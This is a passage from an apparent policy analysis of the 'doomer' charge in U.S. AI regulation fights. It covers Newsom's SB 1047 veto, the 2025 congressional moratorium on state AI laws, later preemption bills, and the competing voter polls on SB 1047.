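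Wiener's letter to Lofgren of 11 August is his fullest written reply to the "doomer" label. He said that certain opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" who worry about science-fiction threats like those in *The Terminator*. He wrote that the bill was about something else, whatever one thought about such risks. He did not accuse Lofgren of using the word or defend people who fear extinction.

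He then tried to show that its actual subject was respectable. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with the same kinds of risk, and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, who had said that Silicon Valley companies should not decide the country's security without constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified the potential threat that their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

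Wiener said that SB 1047 was not about extinction, which set him apart from people who fear it. Defenders of ban advocacy hope moderates will draw this kind of contrast, although Wiener did not mention calls for a pause. But some of his most prominent supporters did fear extinction, so an opponent could point to their statements whenever he said the bill was not about it.

Wiener had a stronger answer to the complaint that he had neglected present harms. California legislators had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He named nine of them, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising and software that makes decisions about people. He added that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of these bills. Fear that doomers were behind the bills cannot explain the companies' opposition to rules on deepfakes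 or automated decisions.

Wiener and Lofgren also disagreed about whether the state was ready to regulate frontier models. Lofgren wrote that the technical standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes such standards, had recently issued a detailed draft. Both descriptions were accurate, since the agency had not yet issued final guidance. Wiener added that leading companies had already promised to test their models, both to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He argued that waiting until the standards were completely clear would mean never legislating.

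### Opposition from Newsom's own party

Lofgren was also one of eight House Democrats from California who asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They relied partly on Fei-Fei Li's article against the bill. The R Street Institute coalition, which said it came "from across the ideological spectrum", later cited the eight in its own request for a veto.

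Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, had joined the bill's opponents in August, calling it well-intentioned but ill-informed. After the veto she thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Her statement, like Andreessen's story of Bootleggers, suggests that AI regulation protects the largest companies from competition.

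OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which counts against that view, because they would have had a reason to support the bill if they had expected it to protect them from smaller rivals. Pelosi could still have been right that it would hurt small companies more, since a law can cost every company money and still leave the largest in a stronger position. But almost all small companies would have been exempt from the bill's duties, so it could have hurt them only indirectly, for example if a developer like Meta stopped releasing open models they used.

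Companies raised the same objections to SB 1047 as to other state AI bills. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules for frontier AI, and Meta was worried about the bill's effect on open models. The start-up investor Y Combinator organized a letter from founders who objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

Opposition from Democrats may have mattered to Newsom regardless of their arguments. Vetoing a safety bill only at the request of investors and large technology companies would have made him look as if he was siding with industry against his own party. Because Pelosi and eight House Democrats also asked for a veto, he could present the veto as taking one side in a disagreement among Democrats.

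### What Newsom wrote

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention doomers, a pause, a ban or extinction. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He called SB 1047 well-intentioned and credited it with having "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill decided which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one or more so, and that a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them.

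Newsom then agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action," and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. He disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

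| Document | Date in 2024 | Main arguments | Doomers, a ban or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, letter to Wiener | 2 August | Cost to start-ups, liability, vague terms, open models, companies leaving the state | None |
| Lofgren, letter to Wiener | 7 August | Wrong risks, no settled standards, the shutdown duty, harm to California's economy | "Hypothetical existential risks" |
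| Wiener, reply to Lofgren | 11 August | The bill covers tangible threats to national security and only the largest models | Quotes "doomers" to reject the label |
| Newsom, veto message | 29 September | Size is the wrong test, smaller models may be dangerous, rules need evidence | None |

Newsom's word choice is the best evidence in the veto message for an indirect influence. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed, praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety", and wanted to protect people from "actual threats". Lofgren had drawn the same contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks. Newsom had heard for months that the bill was based on science fiction, and this might well have led him to ask for more scientific evidence.

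That reading fits poorly with the rest of the message. Newsom praised the work of a federal institute that was writing guidance on national security risks from AI, much the same subject as SB 1047. He also complained that the bill left out small models that could be dangerous, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought AI disasters were fantasy.

Some of Newsom's stated objections were better than others. SB 1047 would indeed have missed a cheap model specialized in biology, however dangerous it was. That was a reason to add a second rule, but not a reason to have no rule for the largest models in the meantime. His remark about basic functions was less accurate, because the bill's duties concerned whether a model could cause critical harm. A developer would not have had to meet a new standard each time someone used the model to summarize an email. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a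 passage-by-passage commentary by thezvi, who supported the bill, described its main requirement as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it."

Newsom also disagreed with much of what the bill's opponents had told Wiener. The next table compares Andreessen Horowitz's main objections with the final bill and the veto message.

| Objection on 2 August | In the final bill | In the veto message |
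|---|---|---|
| The thresholds will catch start-ups | A $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | The bill covers too few models |
| Officers risk prosecution for perjury | Removed | Not mentioned |
| The shutdown duty is too broad | Limited to models the developer controls | Not mentioned |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | Replaced by reasonable care | Not mentioned |
| Civil penalties are excessive | Kept | Not mentioned |
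| Open models are at a disadvantage | No exemption | Not mentioned |
| Existing law is enough | No change | Rejected |
| A state should not regulate this | No change | State action may be justified |
| Innovation will suffer | Still disputed | Partly accepted |

Wiener addressed several of the firm's specific complaints before the bill reached Newsom. Of the remaining complaints, Newsom openly accepted only the general one about innovation. He took nearly the opposite view from Ramaswamy on thresholds, objecting that the bill covered too few models, whereas Ramaswamy had feared it would cover too many companies. Extending the bill to small models to meet Newsom's objection would have given start-ups far more reason to oppose it.

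Business groups welcomed the veto. Jennifer Barrera, the head of the state Chamber of Commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put California's position as a global hub at risk, according to CalChamber (2024). She also said that promoting AI safety through regulation was critical. Wiener said the state had missed an opportunity to lead again, as it had on data privacy and net neutrality, and that "we are all less safe as a result".

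### What a veto message can reveal

Newsom's veto message was his public justification for the decision, and he may have had other reasons even if he believed everything in it. Twelve days earlier, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. He did not mention open models in the message, so it is not a complete account of his concerns.

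The absence of the word "doomer" from Newsom's veto message is weak evidence that the charge did not influence him. He was writing to a Legislature that his own party controlled and that had just passed the bill by a wide margin, and he would have gained nothing by implying that its members had fallen for a movement to stop AI. If there was a 30 percent chance that the charge had influenced him, and a 5 percent chance that he would say so in writing if it had, its absence from the message would lower the first figure only to about 29 percent.

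Newsom's veto message suggests that he did not regard SB 1047 as the first step toward a ban, because it gave supporters of regulation something to quote when they returned with another bill. He could have vetoed the bill on grounds of cost or innovation without mentioning catastrophes, but he endorsed Wiener's reason for acting and rejected the view that there was no problem.

People also lobbied Newsom in private. According to reports, some of them based on anonymous sources, the technology investor Ron Conway was among those who urged him to veto the bill. This is plausible, since Conway is a major investor and political donor, but the reports don't show what he said or which part of it worked. He might have talked about doomers, start-ups leaving the state, or how many of Newsom's allies disliked the bill. Newsom also heard from actors, unions and AI researchers who wanted him to sign,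 and supporters of the bill had access to his office too.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that the state would work with outside experts on AI safeguards, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 because she expected it to harm research and open models. Her involvement is a better clue to whose judgment Newsom trusted, and it fits his remark about open-source developers.

Governor Newsom's later decisions allow a rough check on the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. In 2024 he said that a good law should regulate particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. That was evidently not enough to win his signature, because in 2025 he vetoed two bills that did so, AB 1064 on children's chatbots and SB 7 on software that manages workers.

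A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which applies to large developers of frontier models. He therefore can't have been firmly opposed to singling out the most expensive models. By then he had received a report from the experts he had asked for advice, so his demand for evidence may have been sincere, and he may have thought the report met it. But SB 53 relied on published safety plans and incident reports, and it left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and shutdown requirement. Companies had complained about those two requirements in 2024, though Newsom had mentioned neither in his veto message.

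## The doomer charge in the fight over federal preemption

Opponents of SB 1047 had to persuade only one governor, but legislators in other states kept writing AI bills, and the industry had to fight each one separately. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop them all at once through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

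Supporters of this moratorium on state laws had good reason to use the doomer charge if they thought it worked. Many moderate laws were at stake, and David Sacks, the highest-ranking person making the charge, was on their side. Yet they mostly made other arguments, and few of the people who defeated them could plausibly be called doomers.

### From a House committee to the Senate floor

On 11 May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text that contained the state-law moratorium, in a subsection of a provision on modernizing federal computer systems. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to Tech Policy Press. An amendment to remove it failed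 in committee, and the text went forward in the tax and spending package that Donald Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill.

The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, after Republicans had exempted state laws with criminal penalties from the state-law moratorium, as IAPP reports. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package but later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the package.

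Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the package with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under that procedure, the Byrd Rule requires every provision to have a direct effect on the budget, and a plain ban on state laws has no obvious budgetary effect. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. Under the text he released on 5 June, states could share in a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

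The $500 million was to pass through BEAD, the federal program that pays for rural broadband. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole in the wording would put the program's whole $42 billion at risk for any state that regulated AI. Cruz's committee called the new fund optional. But senators from rural states now had to consider broadband as well as AI, and Axios (2025) judged that tying the two had backfired.

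Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and the loudest opponent in his party. Their compromise would have cut the ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children and performers. Critics pointed out that states could still lose the power to enforce a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew on the night of 30 June and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted to remove it after four in the morning on 1 July, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to the Associated Press story *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, published by WCCB Charlotte.

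The 99 to 1 count makes the opposition look larger than it was, because Cruz voted to remove his provision once he knew it had lost. Before the vote, the Texas Tribune reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed it, along with Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If every Democrat held firm, those four Republicans were enough for a majority of 51. Supporters of the moratorium on state laws therefore needed arguments that would persuade a few conservative senators.

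### What the supporters argued

Cruz's committee published a sample of its supporters' statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. It contains eleven, mostly from trade associations and conservative groups. Sorted by argument, they come out like this (most of the statements made more than one):

| Argument | Statements, out of 11 |
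|---|---|
| AI rules should be national, or at least consistent across states | 9 |
| America must keep its lead or stay competitive | 6, one of which named China |
| State rules burden start-ups and small businesses | 4 |
| The people behind state rules are doomers or want to stop AI | 0 |

The statement closest to the doomer charge came from Club for Growth, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, which said that California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death". The group was predicting the laws' effect and did not say that anyone intended it. The committee chose these statements to impress senators, so they show what Cruz's staff expected to persuade people, but not what lobbyists said in private.

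House members heard much the same at a hearing on 21 May. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired it, warned that heavy rules could kill the next great American start-up and that China was close behind, according to the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had also opposed SB 1047, told members that legislators had already introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), he called the trend the "European-ification of American technology policy". Both men pointed to Europe as their example of where regulation leads, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had often pointed to the doomers.

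### How good the patchwork argument is

If fifty states set different AI rules, a company that sells one product across the country has to follow the strictest, build several versions, or leave some states. At worst, two states may set rules that no single product can satisfy.

The count of 1,000 bills exaggerates the problem, since most bills fail. CCIA, the trade group that had led the opposition to California's bill on children's chatbots, later counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. Many of those laws also can't conflict with one another. For example, a Tennessee law that protects singers from AI imitations does not make it harder to comply with a Colorado law on hiring software.

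CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group's economist expected from faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mainly a forecast of economic growth, based on the group's own assumptions, and is little evidence of what conflicting state laws cost.

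The patchwork argument still has some merit, and some opponents of the state-law moratorium admitted it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the May hearing that a patchwork of state laws was "not good for innovation, for business, or consumers". But she objected that Congress would have less reason to act once it had blocked state laws. The Consumer Technology Association expected a ten-year pause to give Congress time to write a national framework. Trahan had the better evidence, because the same committee had already failed to pass a national privacy law. The patchwork argument supports a single national rule, but the moratorium would have blocked the states' rules without creating a national one.

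The argument about China has a similar gap. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States and was catching up in capability anyway. Strict rules evidently don't have to stop progress. A supporter of preemption could answer that Chinese companies at least deal with one national government, but that is again a reason to write a national law.

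Someone can make any of these arguments without thinking less of people who fear AI. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* argues against state rules while granting that AI "could trigger an existential crisis if mismanaged". A reader who accepts both points would want Congress to regulate frontier models, which is roughly what many supporters of SB 1047 also wanted.

### Cruz and Sacks

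Cruz had come closest to the doomer charge a year earlier. In the summer of 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, he complained that wealthy AI entrepreneurs "hype up AI inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous" and then place former employees in government to write the rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* records that he called this regulatory capture and described the existential dangers as "all theoretical". In Andreessen's terms, Cruz was accusing the Bootleggers, but he did not say that the companies or their allies wanted a ban.

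By the time Ted Cruz was promoting the state-law moratorium, even this had mostly disappeared from his speeches. On 8 May 2025 he opened a hearing with Sam Altman by talking about China, European regulation and the light rules of the early internet, including what he described as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. A transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025) shows him blaming President Biden for an executive order that "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and inspired similar efforts in the states. He also called friendly-sounding rules "a wolf in sheep's clothing", which resembles the claim that a mild safety bill hides a ban, but the danger he described was bureaucracy.

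Sacks did attack doomers while the package was before Congress. At the end of May, he and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast spent much of an episode on them. They accused Anthropic of spreading fear as a business strategy, and effective altruists of faking grassroots support and seeking global control of AI. They linked Anthropic and the effective altruists to "woke AI" and to calls for a pause. Around the same time, Sacks warned Republicans on X that if they repeated claims about job losses, they might be falling for a campaign by the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

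The accusation about a pause was unfair to Anthropic, which was building frontier models as fast as its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the state-law moratorium, but he also said "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it" and that the only choice was to steer. The hosts also agreed several times that AI posed an existential risk, though they sometimes seemed to mean the loss of jobs.

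In the same episode they discussed the budget package without mentioning the moratorium on state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Sacks supported the moratorium. The timing suggests that he was also punishing Anthropic for lobbying against it. He addressed his post to Republicans, whose votes Cruz needed. But nobody in the episode cited doomers as a reason to override state law.

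### Who defeated it, and why

State officials gave Republican senators the most political cover. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes their support for "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but they would not accept a provision that took away states' powers to protect their citizens. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the provision, and Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* counts 260 state legislators among its opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress opposed it too.

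Many of these people were defending laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, worried about losing new protections against AI-generated child pornography. Her legislature meets every two years, so it could not have responded quickly if Congress had blocked them. Tennessee had laws to protect children and musicians, and Blackburn said in a statement to MeriTalk that the compromise could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Parents whose children had died after harm online also asked senators to remove the provision.

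| Opponent | Main reason given | Connection with fear of extinction or calls for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | Children, musicians, distrust of large technology companies | None in her statements |
| Sanders and 16 other governors | States' power to protect citizens | None; they wanted American "AI dominance" |
| Paxton | Texas laws on child protection | None; she wanted "light touch" regulation |
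| Cantwell | Consumer protection and broadband money | None in her statements |
| Steve Bannon | Ten years without rules for "tech bros" | Later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Alliance for Secure AI | States can test rules for the country | Planned advertisements about AI "going rogue" |

The doomer label would have fitted part of the coalition. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office on the night her compromise collapsed, according to Woolf, so Bannon, who soon afterwards backed a ban, may have influenced the senator who mattered most. Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had co-sponsored SB 1047, wrote to House leaders on 13 May to oppose the provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, lobbied members of Congress.

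These groups, like everyone else, mostly talked about federalism and consumer protection. The main exception was the Alliance for Secure AI, which planned advertisements on conservative channels to remind viewers that Cruz and other Republican politicians had once been alarmed about superhuman AI. The group thought fear of advanced AI was useful against the industry's side, and it hoped to embarrass Cruz with his own words.

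Sanders and Blackburn did not keep away from allies who wanted a ban, as they might have if ban advocates taint moderates. This is weak evidence against that theory, though, because few Republicans in June 2025 would have associated opposition to Cruz's provision with a campaign to stop AI. The statement on superintelligence was still four months away, and Bernie Sanders had not yet called for a moratorium on data centers.

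### The label that Cruz did use

Cruz accused his opponents of hidden left-wing motives. In late June he said that any Republican who voted to remove the provision was giving "a massive gift to communist China" and supporting "the DEI speech police", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. When he withdrew the compromise he had negotiated with Blackburn, he blamed people and groups who he said hated the moratorium on state AI laws. His list left out the Republican governors but included China, Governor Newsom, the leader of a teachers' union and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI".

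This is the best evidence of how the doomer charge would have worked if Cruz had relied on it. "Woke AI" was probably the stronger label with conservative senators, who had fought over diversity programs for years and may hardly have heard of effective altruism. It still failed, because it was not believable that the governor of Arkansas was working for the DEI speech police. Calling her a doomer would have been just as implausible, since she had written enthusiastically about AI dominance in her letter.

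Sacks later gave his own explanation in the podcast that MeriTalk covered that autumn. He thought Republicans had not wanted to be seen helping "Big Tech", which he accused of censoring them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Blackburn's statement supports this. Both explanations suggest that the senators were concerned with who would benefit from the provision, which a story about who was funding its critics does not address.

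The industry also faced a harder task than it had in California, where doubts about a bill's supporters might have been enough to make one governor hesitate. To override the states, Cruz had to assemble a majority for something new. Attacking the other side gives a senator a reason to distrust state laws, but it leaves open what will protect children in Tennessee once those laws are gone.

### The defense bill and the executive order

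Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Hawley and Blackburn were still opposed, and outside the budget process the measure would need 60 votes in the Senate. By early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Reason (2025) reported.

The doomer charge was more common by then. Sacks complained about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that month, and the industry's main election spending group made a similar charge. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, portrayed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress, as a tool of the effective altruism movement. But these attacks targeted donors and a candidate, none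 of whom had a vote on the defense bill. The Republicans who blocked preemption were hearing arguments about states' rights and children from their own side.

On 11 December, Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some of their BEAD money, a new form of the broadband condition that had failed in the Senate. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold some funds, but only courts or Congress can override state laws.

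These provisions apply to laws according to how burdensome they are, regardless of what their promoters believe. The doomer charge was also a poor fit for Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the Justice Department challenged early on. Even a hostile account of the campaign for preemption, Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), summed up its motives as "conservative ideology, cash, and China".

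### The charge moves to Republican states

Supporters of preemption still had to deal with Republican legislators who wanted their own AI laws, and conservative writers found a clearer use for the doomer charge in that dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* examined two groups behind such bills, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Encode replied that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties.

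The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* went further in attacking Utah's HB 286. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had testified for the bill, as had parents who described how chatbots harmed their children. The Dossier pointed out that Gordon-Levitt had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2017 and that his wife had sat on the board of one of the movement's charities. The article portrayed concern for children as a cover that activists used to bring AI regulation to Republican states.

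The connections were real, and a legislator could reasonably want to know about them, but they don't show that the parents were insincere or that the bill would stop anyone from building AI. The article also reported a poll in which 91 percent of Republicans supported the bill. The Secure AI Project commissioned that poll, so the figure may be too high, but support would have to be far lower to suggest that outsiders had planted the idea.

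This version of the charge suits the preemption fight better than the one on Sacks's podcast. It gives conservatives who defend states' rights a reason to doubt the laws their own states are writing. But whoever makes the charge has to persuade them that they are being used, which is harder to tell an ally than an opponent.

### Preemption with safety rules attached

The proposals of 2026 looked less and less like Cruz's. On 20 March the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it also required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates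 and House Democrats quickly objected to the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Supporters of this kind of preemption can't easily use the doomer charge, because they are offering moderate regulation themselves. Obernolte has proposed audits, so calling audits a step toward a ban would discredit his own proposal too. The companies' representatives kept to the patchwork argument, which applies to strict and lenient state laws alike.

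Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as SB 1047. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

These exceptions would leave much of the 2025 coalition with less to fight for. Sanders, Paxton and Blackburn had defended laws on children, deepfakes and musicians, and the rules for frontier models survived along with those laws. The FRONTIER Act separates the frontier rules from the rest. If Congress debates the frontier rules alone, a larger share of their defenders will be people who worry about catastrophe, and opponents will find it easier to call them doomers.

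So far events have gone the other way. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November replaces the ban on new state duties with a federal floor, which would preempt weaker state laws but let states keep stricter ones. That would preserve most of the patchwork of state laws that the industry has been trying to remove.

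The patchwork argument has lost some force in the states too. In May 2026 CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would create a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont had stopped a bill two years earlier partly because he didn't want one state to act alone, but this time he signed. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children while Washington handled national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

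Butler, Matt Schruers of CCIA and Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator behind the Utah bill, debated preemption in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI. Schruers based his case for a national standard on practical conflicts, such as online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. Fiefia thought Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". He had withdrawn his bill earlier in the year and planned to bring it back next session.

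## Whether the charge persuades voters

People who made the doomer charge mostly addressed officials, investors and others who already followed AI policy. They made it on X, on podcasts and in newsletters, to audiences that often knew what effective altruism was. Most voters probably don't, so an accusation that worries a Senate aide may mean nothing to them. The 2026 elections and polls on SB 1047 give some idea of how voters respond to the charge, although neither was designed to test it.

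### The rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 promoted polls with nearly opposite results. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned one of them in May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Interviewers asked 800 likely voters about a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create a biological weapon, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The interviewers mentioned no costs or opposing arguments, and 77 percent of voters supported the proposal.

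In September YouGov gave almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters for Economic Security Project Action, a group linked to another co-sponsor. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78 percent in favor and 12 percent against. The sample was national, however, and Governor Newsom answered only to Californians.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a very different result shortly before the Legislature's final votes. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28 percent of 1,005 likely California voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. His firm, Bold Decision, surveyed them between 9 and 12 August. Just before answering, respondents read that under the bill "small startup companies" would risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California.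 The description did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. In an earlier question, they had read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs.

Senator Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". His objection was mostly fair, because almost no small start-up would have spent enough on training to come under the bill. But the draft at the time did include the new state agency mentioned in the question. Wiener removed it three days after the survey ended.

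The AI Policy Institute tried to present both sides in its polls on SB 1047. In its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59 percent of 1,000 Californians supported the bill in July and 20 percent opposed it. Its early August poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, put support at 65 percent and opposition at 25 percent. Critics still had reason to be wary, because the institute is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, publicized the July figures in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

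Dean Ball, who had written the most detailed attack on the origins of SB 1047, then agreed to write a questionnaire with Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute. It described the safety protocols and audits the bill would require, the state board it would create and the lawsuits the Attorney General could bring. It also gave opponents' warning that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 53 percent supported it.

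| Poll in 2024 | Sample | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, for a co-sponsor | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and safeguards, no opposing argument | 77% | – |
| July, by the AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August, promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines, bureaucrats and departing companies | 28% | 46% |
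| September, for a group linked to a co-sponsor | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Safety tests and safeguards, no opposing argument | 78% | 12% |
| September, worded by Ball and Colson | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Support for SB 1047 varied by 50 points within four months, mostly because polls described the bill differently. Few voters probably had a settled opinion of it, so they judged the description they were given. When the description covered only safety tests, more than three quarters approved. Support was about 15 points lower when the description also included the opponents' arguments, and it collapsed when voters were given almost only those arguments.

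The same thing happened with the question of who should regulate AI. Rosenblatt asked whether federal or state policy would be best, and voters preferred federal policy by 51 percent to 25. Ball and Colson asked what California should do if Congress did not act, and 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead, while 34 percent would leave it to the federal government.

The jointly worded poll is the best guide to what Californians would have thought after a short, fair debate, but it can't show whether a month of television advertisements from one side would have changed their minds.

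### The charge as a survey question

The July poll came closest to testing the doomer charge. Its summary of the opponents' case included the claim that supporters of the bill "are fear mongering". Support led opposition by 39 points in that poll and by 37 points in September, when Ball and Colson left the claim out. The accusation had no visible effect, though the polls also differed in their dates, samples and other arguments. "Fear mongering" is also milder than the doomer charge, since someone can exaggerate a danger without wanting to ban anything. No published poll on SB 1047 included a test in which a random half of respondents heard that the bill's backers wanted to stop AI development, which would have shown what the charge adds to the objections about cost.

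When Ball and Colson also gave voters fuller arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they added the names of prominent people on each side, the supporters' lead narrowed, with 48 percent agreeing more with them and 33 percent with the opponents. The supporters named included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco.

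This is the strongest hint in these polls that voters might be swayed by who supports or opposes a bill. But the question repeated some of the opponents' practical objections along with the names, so the names may not have caused the change. Even if they did, Democratic voters might have been following Pelosi rather than growing suspicious of Hinton. A list that introduced the supporters as doomers funded by effective altruist billionaires might have reduced support further, or it might have puzzled people.

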